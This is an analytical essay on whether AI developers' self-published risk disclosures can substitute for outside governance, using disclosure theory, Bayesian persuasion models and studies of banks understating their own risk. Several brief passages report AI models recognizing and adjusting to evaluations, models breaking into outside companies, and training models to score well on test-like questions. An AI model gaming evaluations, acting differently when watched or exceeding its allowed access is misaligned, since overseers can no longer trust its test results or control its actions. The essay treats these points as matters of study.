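# Can disclosure replace governance when a company defines its own risk metric?

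## What disclosure is meant to do, and what it means to control the metric

On November 17, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, roughly the ability to speed up AI research, and that Sol does not (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Because OpenAI set the threshold and chose the tests, a reader cannot tell from this result whether Sol is safe or the threshold is high.

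Much of what the public knows about the dangers of the most capable AI models comes from the companies that train them, the frontier developers. These companies publish safety frameworks (policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do at each threshold), system cards for individual models, and in some cases periodic risk reports, in which they argue how much danger their models pose overall. Some of this disclosure is voluntary, and some is now required by law, for instance under California's SB 53. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) object that the organizations that build the models also decide what counts as passing. They point out that Boeing would not be the only judge of whether its aircraft may fly (the 737 MAX complicates that example), and that drug companies do not have the last word on their own trials.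 How far this objection holds depends on what disclosure should achieve.

### Disclosure, governance, metric, threshold

Disclosure means that a company, the discloser, publishes information about a risk it creates. The rules or promises under which it publishes form a disclosure regime. Governance consists of rules that constrain a party's conduct and that someone else enforces. A licensing law would be governance in this sense, but a safety framework that a developer writes, interprets and can amend by itself is not, however strict its wording.

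A risk metric is a quantity together with the test method that produces it. The method belongs in the definition because the number of hacking tasks a model solves depends on which tasks it is given, how many attempts it gets and which tools it can use. A threshold is the value of the metric at which a duty or restriction should take effect.

The political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability helps distinguish disclosure from governance. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies it to AI using three conditions: outsiders can observe what the agent does (information), a competent body can make the agent justify it (debate), and that body can impose consequences (judgment). Disclosure meets at most the first condition. Rost finds all three in US regulation of medical devices that contain AI, where the Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before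 sale, advisory committees discuss it, and the agency can recall a device or withdraw its authorization. A law that compels a company to publish governs publication, but it doesn't change the risk itself unless publication leads to further action.

### From publication to changed conduct

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil have given the fullest account of what that something else might be. Their book *Full Disclosure* (2007) compares eighteen disclosure policies, fifteen of them American. Three years earlier, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, had drawn the sequence as an "action cycle" with six parts:

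1. A government creates the disclosure regime.
2. The company publishes information that it would otherwise have kept.
3. Users of the information notice it and work out what it means for them. They may be buyers, investors or residents, and also legislators or regulators.
4. The users act differently, for example by buying another product.
5. The company notices the change and works out what it costs.
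6. The company alters its product or practice.

The cycle can fail at any step, and it can also be completed without doing any good. A shopper who uses nutrition labels to find cookies that are low in calories and high in saturated fat has responded to the label, but has not lowered the risk of heart disease, as Congress intended the labels to do.

*Governance by Transparency*, the book's first chapter, uses car rollover ratings as its leading example. In 2000, after a wave of deaths in top-heavy SUVs with defective tires, Congress required a rollover rating for each model but did not regulate the cars' design. Regulators tested each new model and gave it one to five stars. Five stars meant a chance of 10% or less of rolling over in a single-vehicle crash, and one star meant 40% or more. In 2001, thirty SUV models had only one or two stars; by 2005, only one did. This is a before-and-after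 comparison, and stability-control technology was spreading in the same years, although the chapter credits the ratings with part of that spread too. The metric also improved. The first formula used only a car's center of gravity and track width, and in 2004 regulators added driving maneuvers because the law required them to work toward a road test.

Los Angeles County's restaurant grades worked in a similar way. Public inspectors score each kitchen, and the restaurant must post its letter grade in the window. *What Makes Transparency Work?* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007) reports that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to the hospital with food-related illness. In both cases, public officials took the measurement, and neither the carmaker nor the restaurant had a say in the scale.

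Disclosure worked less well for drinking water. In 1996 Congress ordered water authorities to tell customers about contaminants, after an outbreak in Milwaukee had made some 400,000 people ill. Because of lobbying by the authorities and careless drafting, the reports were technical, up to a year out of date, and impossible for customers to compare between towns. They also left out contaminants that entered the water after the filtration plant, including lead from old pipes. Customers in Washington, D.C. read that their water was safe, although officials had known about the lead for years. Measuring the water at the plant could mislead customers even if no one falsified a reading.

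Companies often respond to disclosure before users do, because they can guess how users will react. Fung and colleagues note that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures on their releases came out. A developer that expects a bad result to drive away customers or bring in a regulator likewise has reason to make its model safer before anyone reads the card. But if the developer also controls the metric, it can avoid the bad result by changing the measurement instead, which is often cheaper. Some manufacturers did this too, making what Fung and colleagues call "paper" changes in how they estimated their releases.

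Law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that the cycle works in most cases. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they found several hundred disclosure mandates in the statutes of three American states, surveyed the empirical studies, and concluded that such mandates chronically fail. They think failure is inherent in the technique, because success requires lawmakers, disclosers and readers to do a long series of things they are unlikely to manage. They add that mandates can drive out better regulation. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that mandates do seem to work in many situations. The two professors mostly criticize forms that a borrower or a patient has to read before making a choice, whereas system cards also have expert readers, who can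 cope with technical text. But the difficulty with a company-defined metric arises earlier, when the company constructs the number, so it affects expert readers too.

### Five choices

A discloser may control a metric in up to five ways. Each can change the published result while the model stays the same.

1. What the company measures. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has three tracked categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A danger outside the tracked categories has no such threshold to cross.
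2. How the company runs the test. This includes elicitation, the effort made to bring out the most a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that promises prompt engineering, fine-tuning (additional training) and the use of software tools, so as not to underestimate the model. Its score for outside vetting of test protocols is 25%, partly because the developer seeks outside input only "as deemed appropriate".
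3. Where the threshold lies. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, among other possibilities, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI wrote that sentence, and OpenAI judges how many is "many".
4. Which models the company tests, and when it reports. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recalls that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1.
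5. What the company publishes and what it blacks out. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. According to Freedman and Hadfield, no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if the company had kept quiet.

A company that defines its own metric can avoid a duty without reporting a false result. Suppose the duty applies once a model solves 50 out of 100 tasks. The model solves 40 with one attempt per task and no tools, and 60 with ten attempts per task and a code editor. Both results are accurate, but only the second triggers the duty. A reader told only that the model is "below the threshold" doesn't know what the threshold is, how the model scored, or how it was tested.

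### The argument in premises

The case against relying on such disclosure has five premises.

1. Disclosure reduces a risk only if outsiders can learn from it roughly how large the risk is, and can then make a large risk costly for the company.
2. Frontier developers make most of the five choices about their own metrics.
3. A company that makes these choices can report a favorable result without reducing the risk.
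4. Companies have a motive to do so, and some act on it.
5. Outsiders cannot correct for the choices, because they cannot see the evidence behind the result.

Conclusion: disclosure on a metric that the company defines cannot do the work of governance.

Different kinds of evidence test different premises. Laws and company documents show who makes the choices (premise 2). Comparisons of reported with independently measured risk in other industries can show that risk may be high even when reports are favorable (premises 3 and 4), although a gap alone does not show which choice produced it. Official inquiries can uncover motive and method inside a single firm, but they usually open after something has gone wrong, so they provide little evidence of how common a practice is. Experiments, and rule changes that moved control of a measure from one party to another, come closest to isolating control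 as the cause. Formal economic models help assess whether readers who know the company's motive can discount what it tells them (premise 5). Investigators who have worked inside AI companies can compare what they saw with what the public could read. The second half of premise 1 needs evidence on whether anybody acts when the news is bad.

The fifth premise already has some support. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. The Transformer article cites an independent analyst who went through OpenAI's published biological tests for o1-preview, an earlier model, and could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and who doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

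There is also evidence against the fourth premise. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, under its own framework, it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in a new model. Three months later it placed Astra above its "High" threshold for self-improvement. So a company that controls a metric does not always distort it. But OpenAI sells capable models, so admitting to these capabilities could also help its sales, whereas a carmaker gets no such benefit from reporting a poor rollover score.

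Some weaknesses in a reported result would remain even if an outside body had full control of the metric. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Models can also recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI reported more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, and Rost argues that disclosure loses its effectiveness once a system adjusts its behavior to the evaluation.

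### A weak claim and a strong one

The conclusion has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that outsiders learn less from a result when the company disclosing it controls the metric than when someone else has fixed the metric. This requires only that some companies sometimes use this control and that readers cannot fully correct for it. The strong version is that such disclosure cannot substitute for governance at all.

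If governance means that an outsider enforces limits on conduct, then disclosure alone cannot replace it, by definition. The question worth testing is whether disclosure on a company-defined metric could ever hold a risk as low as an enforced limit would. Toxic-release reporting makes it harder to say that it never could, because manufacturers supplied the figures themselves and Fung and colleagues still credit the program with a fall in overall releases. But *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the last chapter of *Full Disclosure*, acknowledges that no one audited the data systematically and that no one knows how accurate they are. The main evidence that the program worked therefore rests on the same self-reported figures whose reliability is in question.

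The same chapter lends some support to the strong claim, even though Fung, Graham and Weil think well of disclosure. They call it a complement to other public intervention, not a replacement. They list six conditions under which it works best, and one is that society can accept uneven results. Congress banned leaded gasoline instead of labeling it and letting drivers choose, because it would not leave some communities' children more exposed to lead than others. The gravest AI risks are more like lead than restaurant hygiene in this respect, since they would fall on people who never bought the product or read the card.

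The argument's most serious difficulty concerns another of the six conditions, agreement on how to measure the problem. Ajeya Cotra, who works on outside investigations of AI developers, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no settled method exists for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that the companies' claims on the subject are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra concludes that, for now, getting companies and outsiders to publish far more evidence matters more than verifying existing claims. If Cotra is right, regulators have no independent metric to adopt, at least for this risk, and taking the choice of metric away from the developer would not by itself produce one.

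## What economic theory predicts when the discloser designs the test

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what a buyer can learn from a seller who decides what to reveal. Their best-known early result favors disclosure so strongly that disclosure laws seem unnecessary. Later work still assumed a truthful company and a rational reader but let the company choose the test, and the favorable result no longer held.

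### Unraveling

Suppose a company sells a product whose safety is good, middling or poor. Buyers would pay $90 for a product they knew was good, $30 for a middling one and nothing for a poor one. Without further information, they think the three levels are equally likely. The company knows its product's safety level and can prove it at no cost. It may stay silent, but it cannot lie.

If every company stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, $40. A company with a good product would then prove its quality and charge $90. Buyers would now expect a silent company's product to be middling or poor, worth $15 on average, so a company with a middling product would prove its quality too and charge $30. Only companies with poor products would stay silent, and buyers would pay nothing for those products. Economists call this unraveling.

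Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, proved the result for a single seller and any number of quality levels. In Grossman's example, a rational buyer concludes that a box of apples labeled "at least six" holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for "persuasion games", such as those between a salesman and a buyer or a regulated firm and its regulator. The regulator assumes the worst about anything the firm withholds, so the firm does best to withhold nothing.

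The result rests on three conditions:

- Readers can verify what the company claims. A buyer can weigh a diamond, but as Grossman notes, nobody can check a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, because "best" is too vague. Milgrom assumes even more, namely that the buyer can verify that the seller has held nothing back.
- Readers know that the company has the information.
- Everyone ranks the possible findings in the same order. Grossman's buyers are identical, so they all agree on which of two products is better.

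Grossman inferred that when disclosure is free, a law against lying makes a law compelling disclosure unnecessary. But he urged extreme caution about this conclusion because the theorem behind it fails when disclosure is costly.

### When silence pays

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts that would move the share price without harming the business. Dye's answer removes the second condition. As *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) summarizes it, if a manager may have nothing to report, managers with bad news can hide among those with no news. In the example above, if a quarter of companies have no test result and the rest divide equally among good, middling and poor, companies with good and middling products still prove their quality. Half the silent companies' products are now untested, worth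 $40 on average, and half are poor, worth nothing, so buyers pay $20 for a silent company's product. That price is right for the group as a whole, but a poor product sells for $20 more than it would if buyers knew its quality.

An inconclusive test has the same effect as a missing one. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, for example, a seller stays silent about a bad result and passes it off as an inconclusive one. When a system card contains no result for some danger, a reader often cannot tell whether the developer skipped the test, got no clear result, or withheld a bad one.

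Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure also stops the unraveling. Suppose proof costs $40, perhaps because it gives away secrets to competitors. A company with a good product still gains by paying for it, since it keeps $50 after the cost and would get only $40 if everyone kept quiet. A company with a middling product would lose $10 by proving its quality, so it stays silent, and a poor product sells alongside it for $15. AI developers face such costs too, because a detailed account of a biological test could help a competitor or someone who wants a weapon. A developer with good results may therefore have a respectable reason to withhold the details, which makes it easier for a developer with bad results to withhold them without suspicion.

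*Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) presents a model in which managers disclose only sufficiently good news, but public information can lead them to disclose more of their own information.

### A test designed to persuade

So far, the company has known the quality of its product and chosen only whether to reveal it. An AI developer must run tests to learn how dangerous its AI model is, so it also chooses how much anyone, including itself, will learn. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes that choice. Its example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, chooses which investigation to run, and must report all the findings. The example's numbers also fit a developer that needs a regulator's permission to release an AI model.

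Both sides believe the model has a 30% chance of being safe. The regulator considers a wrongful release and a wrongful refusal equally bad, so it permits release when the chance of safety is at least 50%. The developer wants release whether or not the model is safe. The developer designs a test, the regulator sees the design and its error rates, and the developer then publishes the result whatever it is.

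Out of 1,000 models, 300 are safe and 700 are not. Without a test, the regulator refuses every model. With a perfect test, it releases the 300 safe ones. The developer can get more models released with a test that passes every safe model and 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Then 600 models pass, half of them unsafe. Each model that passes has a 50% chance of being safe, which is just enough for the regulator to release it, so the regulator releases all 600.

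The regulator decided correctly in 700 cases, releasing 300 safe models and refusing 400 unsafe ones. It would have been right just as often if it had refused all 1,000 models. The test only replaced 300 wrongful refusals with 300 wrongful releases, even though the developer published every result honestly and the regulator knew from the start what the test was for.

The fraction 3/7 follows from Bayes's rule. If a share *x* of unsafe models passes, the chance that a model that passes is safe is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*). The developer raises *x* until this chance falls to the level *t* that the regulator requires, which gives *x* = (3/7) × (1 − *t*)/*t*. This is 3/7 for *t* = 0.5 and 1/21, or about 5%, for *t* = 0.9.

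| Test | Unsafe models that pass | All models released | Unsafe share of released models | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none tested | 0% | none released | 70% |
| Developer's choice, 50% confidence required | 42.9% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Developer's choice, 90% confidence required | 4.8% | 33.3% | 10% | 96.7% |
| Perfect | 0% | 30% | 0% | 100% |

A stricter standard thus forces the developer to choose a more informative test, but whether the regulator is better off depends on why it demands 90%. If it considers one wrongful release as bad as nine wrongful refusals, 90% is its break-even point, and it again gains nothing, because 33 wrongful releases in 1,000, each counted nine times, are about as bad as the 300 wrongful refusals it would have made with no test. If it considers the two mistakes equally bad but binds itself in advance to demand 90%, its mistakes fall from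 300 to 33. It gains because it has committed to refusing models it would otherwise have been willing to release.

Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver who can commit to rejecting anything short of certainty forces the sender to reveal everything. But the sender can reveal no more than the best available test would show. Suppose that 30% of models are safe, and that the best test passes all of them and 10% of the unsafe ones. A model that passes is then 81% likely to be safe, so a regulator committed to approving only models that are at least 90% likely to be safe would refuse every model, including the safe ones.

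The example is relevant to the premise that outsiders cannot correct for a company's choices. This regulator corrects for them perfectly, believing exactly what the evidence warrants. It still cannot tell the 300 safe models that passed from the 300 unsafe ones, because the test recorded no difference between them.

A regulator that refuses by default at least gives the developer a reason to test. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains from providing information only if the receiver would not otherwise do what the sender wants. If the regulator's starting belief were 60% instead of 30%, it would permit release with no test, and the developer would gain nothing from an informative one. The same is true of a company that needs no permission and whose customers are already willing to buy. A developer that shares some of the regulator's concerns will not necessarily test more rigorously.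 Greater agreement can make the test it chooses either more informative or less, because it may need less evidence to persuade the regulator.

### Why sellers choose easy tests

The regulator in this example always knows which test the developer ran. DeMarzo and colleagues study a seller whose choice of test becomes known only if the seller discloses a result. Every test has some chance of producing no usable result, so a seller who dislikes the result can claim that the test didn't produce one.

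They find that the seller ends up with the test that makes silence look as bad as possible. Suppose buyers expect test A and pay $44 for a silent seller's product. Test B detects poor quality better, so if buyers knew the seller had used B, they would pay only $35 when the seller stayed silent. The seller can secretly switch to B, publish a good result and sell at full price, or stay silent after a bad result and collect $44. Because this switch is profitable, buyers cannot go on expecting A. Only the test that gives a silent seller the lowest price leaves no profitable switch.

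One reassuring consequence is that sellers prefer accurate tests to noisy ones. However, accuracy matters to them only near the line between results they publish and results they hide. A pass/fail test with its pass mark on that line serves them as well as a detailed score, so they will use it if it is cheaper. The pass mark is also too low.

In an example from DeMarzo and colleagues, an asset is equally likely to be good or bad. A test yields no result 2% of the time, and its typical error is as large as the difference between good and bad. The seller prefers to set the pass mark at a 19.4% chance that the asset is good, which would pass about 81% of bad assets and 95% of good ones. The most informative pass mark, the one that brings prices closest to true values, is near 50%. It would pass about 30% of bad assets and two-thirds of good ones.

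A regulator can therefore improve what buyers learn by raising the minimum pass mark, and sellers will choose exactly that minimum. DeMarzo and colleagues add that when testing is expensive, a suitable minimum also reduces spending on tests, because fewer sellers take them. The preference for easy tests has exceptions. A seller who already has private good news may choose a harder test to stand out, and a monopoly certifier who charges a fee sets a higher standard than sellers would, though fewer sellers take the test.

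For AI, the analysis is most useful as a warning about pass marks. It measures success by how closely prices follow quality and gives no extra weight to a catastrophe that harms people outside the sale. A regulator concerned about such harm would have reason to set the pass mark even higher.

### The best of five runs

A company that can choose which results to show can get the effect of a lax test by repeating a strict one. Suppose again that a test passes every safe AI model and 10% of unsafe ones. An unsafe model has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of failing five independent runs, and so a 41% chance of passing at least one. If the company shows only the best run, the false-pass rate rises from 10% to 41%, close to the 43% that the developer chose in the persuasion example.

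If the initial probability of safety is 30%, a pass raises it to 81% when the test was run only once, but to just 51% when the company reports the best of five runs. A reader who doesn't know about the other four runs will believe 81%. A regulator who knows about them and requires a 50% probability of safety will still permit release, but would refuse if there had been six runs, because the probability would then be 48%.

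In a test for dangerous capabilities, the best run for the company is the one in which the AI model did worst. The same arithmetic applies to a public leaderboard if a company enters several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent between runs. If a test misses a danger for the same reason every time, repeating it helps the company very little and the rate stays near 10%. A company that changes the prompts, tools or time limit between runs has more chances of a lucky result.

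Milgrom analyzed a similar problem, in which a salesman has many observations but the buyer can take in only a few. The salesman shows the most favorable ones. The buyer knows how many exist and assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown, and so forms a sound judgment. Milgrom left open the case in which the buyer cannot check how many observations there are. Readers of system cards are usually in that position.

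### Goodhart's law

In the analyses above, the product is fixed and the company chooses only what others learn about it. Companies can also change the product to suit the measure. Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in a 1975 essay on monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control.

Suppose a developer can lower its risk score by one point either by spending $10 million to remove some of the danger or by spending $1 million to train the AI model to behave well on questions like those in the test. A low score is decent evidence of low danger until it brings the developer permission or customers. The developer then has reason to choose the cheaper method, and the score no longer reflects the danger.

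The law applies to any metric with consequences, including one a regulator sets, but a company that picks its own metric can choose one whose score is easy to improve. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, a survey of the field, describes work by Perez-Richet and Skreta on a test that the company cannot redesign. The company can only choose how often one kind of product produces the result of another, and readers know that rate. This gives it less room to persuade readers than designing the test would, but still some.

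### How well the assumptions fit

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the company cannot hide or distort its test results. They cite clinical trials as a close match. Leading medical journals accept a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, and drug companies submit their trial designs to the Food and Drug Administration in advance. The outcome is the same if the company withholds some of its findings, as long as readers know which test it chose and can verify what it discloses. A developer that tests in private and sets the threshold after seeing the score does not meet this condition.

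Such a developer has less power over its readers than one might expect. In the example, no other way of communicating with a rational reader who knows the company's incentives would get more than 60% of models released. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the assumption of commitment. It considers a central bank whose report a political leader may have influenced, and a firm that reads the report but cannot tell whether this happened.

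In the release example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer publishes a pass regardless of what the test found. The developer can compensate with an official test that passes 36.5% of unsafe models instead of 42.9%. The overall false-pass rate is still 3/7, and the regulator is still right 70% of the time. Distrust therefore leaves the developer no worse off unless the chance of tampering exceeds 3/7. Above that level, a pass cannot persuade the regulator, which refuses every release.

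The developer in the example also knows exactly what the regulator believes and requires. If the regulator wants 60% confidence, no model is released under a test built to deliver 50%. Robertson finds a similar failure in the courtroom version, where a prosecutor who underestimates how strongly the judge dislikes losses cannot persuade at all. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who does not know how common guilt is, although the judge does. If only 25% of AI models are safe rather than 30%, a model that passes the 3/7 test has only a 44% chance of being safe, and the regulator refuses. A developer unsure of these numbers would have to leave a margin, which gives the regulator some real information, but a developer that writes its own threshold knows where that threshold is.

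These results also weaken when risk has more than one dimension. Unraveling requires readers to rank models the same way, and they may disagree about whether a model that is better at finding software flaws but worse at biology than another is safer. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that most theories of voluntary disclosure deal with a single piece of news, while real companies receive many, at different times. Grossman conceded that a disclosure law may help when a product has so many possible defects that buyers do not know what to ask, but thought a broad duty to disclose could lead sellers to publish so much, for fear of lawsuits, that readers could no longer tell good products from bad.

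Finally, these theories assume that the reader knows the test's error rates, which may be their least realistic assumption. A regulator who thinks the false-pass rate is 10% when it is really 43% will take a pass as grounds for 81% confidence when the evidence supports 50%. In principle, unraveling could solve this problem, because a company with a strict test would prove that the test is strict, and readers would assume that other companies' tests are lax. But that works only if someone can establish the error rate, and Cotra's point was that there is no settled way to measure the risk that an AI system might try to escape human control.

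Some indirect evidence suggests that real readers are less rational than the theory assumes. In one of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist facing a rational politician commissions either a fully revealing study or none. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favor the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the audience may not be fully rational or that lobbyists may be able to distort results afterward, but they allow that motives different from those in their example could also explain the pattern.

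### Reputation and liability

A company that expects to publish many reports has a reason to keep its word. Kamenica reports that Best and Quigley identified circumstances in which concern for reputation lets a long-lived sender commit to any test it likes. This makes the persuasion example more realistic, but a developer with a perfect reputation for reporting its results truthfully can still run the test that passes 3/7 of unsafe models. Reputation would improve the test only if customers or regulators punished uninformative tests as well as false reports. Reputation also depends on their discovering the truth afterward, and they have few chances to do so when the harm is a rare catastrophe.

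Liability for false statements has a similar limit. It deters companies from lying, so it helps where the other conditions for unraveling hold. It does not apply to the developer in the persuasion example, who never makes a false statement. In the best-of-five case, "the model passed our test" is literally true, so a court could act only if the law also covered misleading omissions.

Liability for the harm itself changes the result more. Grossman models this liability as a warranty, for cases where a seller cannot prove quality but everyone can see whether the product breaks. Suppose a breakdown costs the buyer $100, and a good product has a 10% chance of breaking down and a bad one 50%. If the seller must pay the $100, it expects to pay $10 for a good product or $50 for a bad one, and the buyer no longer needs to know which it is. A rational buyer will also be suspicious of a seller who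 offers less than full compensation, since the seller gains from such an offer only at the buyer's expense. Grossman takes quality as given, but if a company can improve its product, liability also gives it a reason to do so.

The remedy requires an observable harm, a way to trace it to the product, and a seller able to pay. AI developers could meet these conditions for ordinary damage, such as a faulty program that wipes a customer's files. They could not meet them for the gravest risks, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and the victims may have no contract with it.

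## Studies comparing what firms report with independent measurements

Liability depends on harm that outsiders can observe, and researchers can use the same kind of harm to check a company's risk figures after the fact. They have compared companies' self-reported figures with banks' trading losses, borrowers' defaults, air monitor readings of chemicals, and hospital bills for broken hips.

### How a bank's model sets its capital requirement

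A bank funds its loans and trades mostly with borrowed money, but regulators require part of the funding to come from its shareholders. This money, called capital, absorbs losses first. Banks find capital expensive, especially in bad times, so a bank gains if its assets look safer than they are.

The first international bank capital rules, the Basel I accord of 1988, sorted assets into a few broad groups. A €100 corporate loan required €8 of capital whether the borrower was strong or weak, which encouraged banks to lend to riskier borrowers, who paid more interest. Regulators later tied capital more closely to risk by letting large banks use their own risk models.

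For trading, the model produces a value-at-risk (VaR). A one-day VaR of $10 million at 99% confidence means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators convert this to a ten-day figure by multiplying by √10, then multiply by at least 3, so the bank needs about $95 million of capital. If it reports $8 million instead, it needs about $76 million. The bank chooses how many years of price data to use, how volatile it assumes prices to be, and how closely it assumes they move together. JPMorgan made a choice of this kind when it changed its model in 2012, and official inquiries later examined the change.

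### Trading losses beyond the reported figure

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, compared reported VaR with subsequent losses at 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, using 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013. They counted exceptions, the days on which a bank lost more than its VaR. An accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days, however much risk the bank takes, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR. Too many exceptions therefore mean that the reported VaR was too low.

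The banks seem to have overstated their risk in 2002–2006 and 2010–2013, when they had only 0.09 and 0.15 exceptions per quarter. In the crisis years 2007–2009 they had 1.52. The average over the whole period was 0.54, which made their reporting look accurate. Exceptions were also more common at banks short of capital. A bank whose capital ratio was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate, on simplifying assumptions, that such a bank under-reported its VaR by about 20% and so reduced its capital requirement for trading risk by a fifth. In the last quarter of 2008, after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same difference in capital was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

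Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and removed whatever affected all banks in the same quarter. They did this because a bank that was unprepared for the crisis could lose capital while its model was failing, even if nobody had deliberately understated its risk. Regulators also count exceptions, a check called backtesting, and from the fifth exception in a year they question the model and can demand more capital. A bank that expects to pass that limit anyway has less to lose from another exception. They found that banks with four to eight exceptions in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next one, against 0.28 for banks with three or fewer.

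That result rests on only 24 observations above the limit, and a bank with a poor model would also tend to keep having exceptions. Begley and colleagues reply that model quality should not change abruptly at the limit, and the difference stays about as large (2.48 against 0.50) among banks with two to seven earlier exceptions. They also found that reported VaR followed past market volatility less closely when a bank was short of capital. This suggests that banks were adjusting their volatility assumptions, but the researchers could not see the models.

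### German loans before and after the model counted

For loans, the Basel II accord, which took effect in 2007, let a bank estimate each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a year. The regulators' formula turns this estimate into a capital requirement. An unsecured loan of €100 needs €5.19 of capital at the median estimate in the German data, 0.38%, and €6.09 at an estimate of 0.54%.

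*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, *Journal of Finance*, 2022) studied the 45 German banks that adopted this method. The banks designed the models, but supervisors had to approve each one before a bank could use it to set capital, and approval took years. In the meantime, the capital a bank had to hold depended on its own estimates for some loans but not for others, and it reported estimates for both. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare both sets of estimates with actual defaults from 2008 to 2012. They could also compare two banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year when only one bank's capital depended on its estimate.

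Where the estimates set capital, they averaged 1.8%, while between 2.1% and 3.0% of loans defaulted, depending on the year. Where the estimates did not affect capital, they matched the default rate in 2008 and slightly exceeded it afterward. For the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22 to 29% lower when it counted. The gap was widest for the loans that banks rated safest, where the formula rewards a small reduction most:

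| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults, as a multiple of reported | Capital per €100, as reported | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Random error would produce only part of this pattern. The group of loans with the lowest estimates will include many that a bank rated too low by chance, but random error would also make the estimates in the riskiest group too high, and those were too low as well. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than they had to hold.

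Behn and colleagues also estimated the interest rates that banks charged, using repayments and the borrowers' accounts. Rates averaged 8.8% on loans where the bank's own risk estimates set capital and 7.9% on loans where they did not. The higher rate suggests that the banks knew the first group of loans was not safer. It also counts against the winner's curse, which could explain low risk estimates without bad intent. A borrower tends to go to the bank that judges it most favorably, so a bank lends disproportionately to borrowers its model has overrated. But a bank that had honestly overrated its borrowers should have charged them less. The interest data cover only a small part of the sample.

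The bias was in new lending. In 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Loan officers could, for example, have left out unfavorable impressions of a firm that no supervisor can check. The banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans once those estimates began to count; supervisors might have noticed such a change. Behn and colleagues say their study isn't about outright fraud.

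The gap arose even though supervisors had approved the models. They reviewed models one at a time, so they had fewer loans from which to detect a bias, and they did not see interest rates. Behn and colleagues doubt that models supplied by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted to those too. If they are right, taking the metric away from the company would reduce the bias but not remove it.

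### Fifteen banks, the same borrowers

Large American loans often have several lenders, each of which must estimate the same borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used regulators' data on the estimates 15 banks reported for 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. They compared each bank's estimate with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

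Banks with less capital reported lower risk. On average, a bank's risk estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower for each percentage point its main capital ratio was lower. Across whole loan portfolios, the difference between banks with low and high capital reached about one percentage point. This difference was smaller for borrowers with publicly traded shares, about which outsiders know more. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest they charged. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), the published version, reaches the same conclusions.

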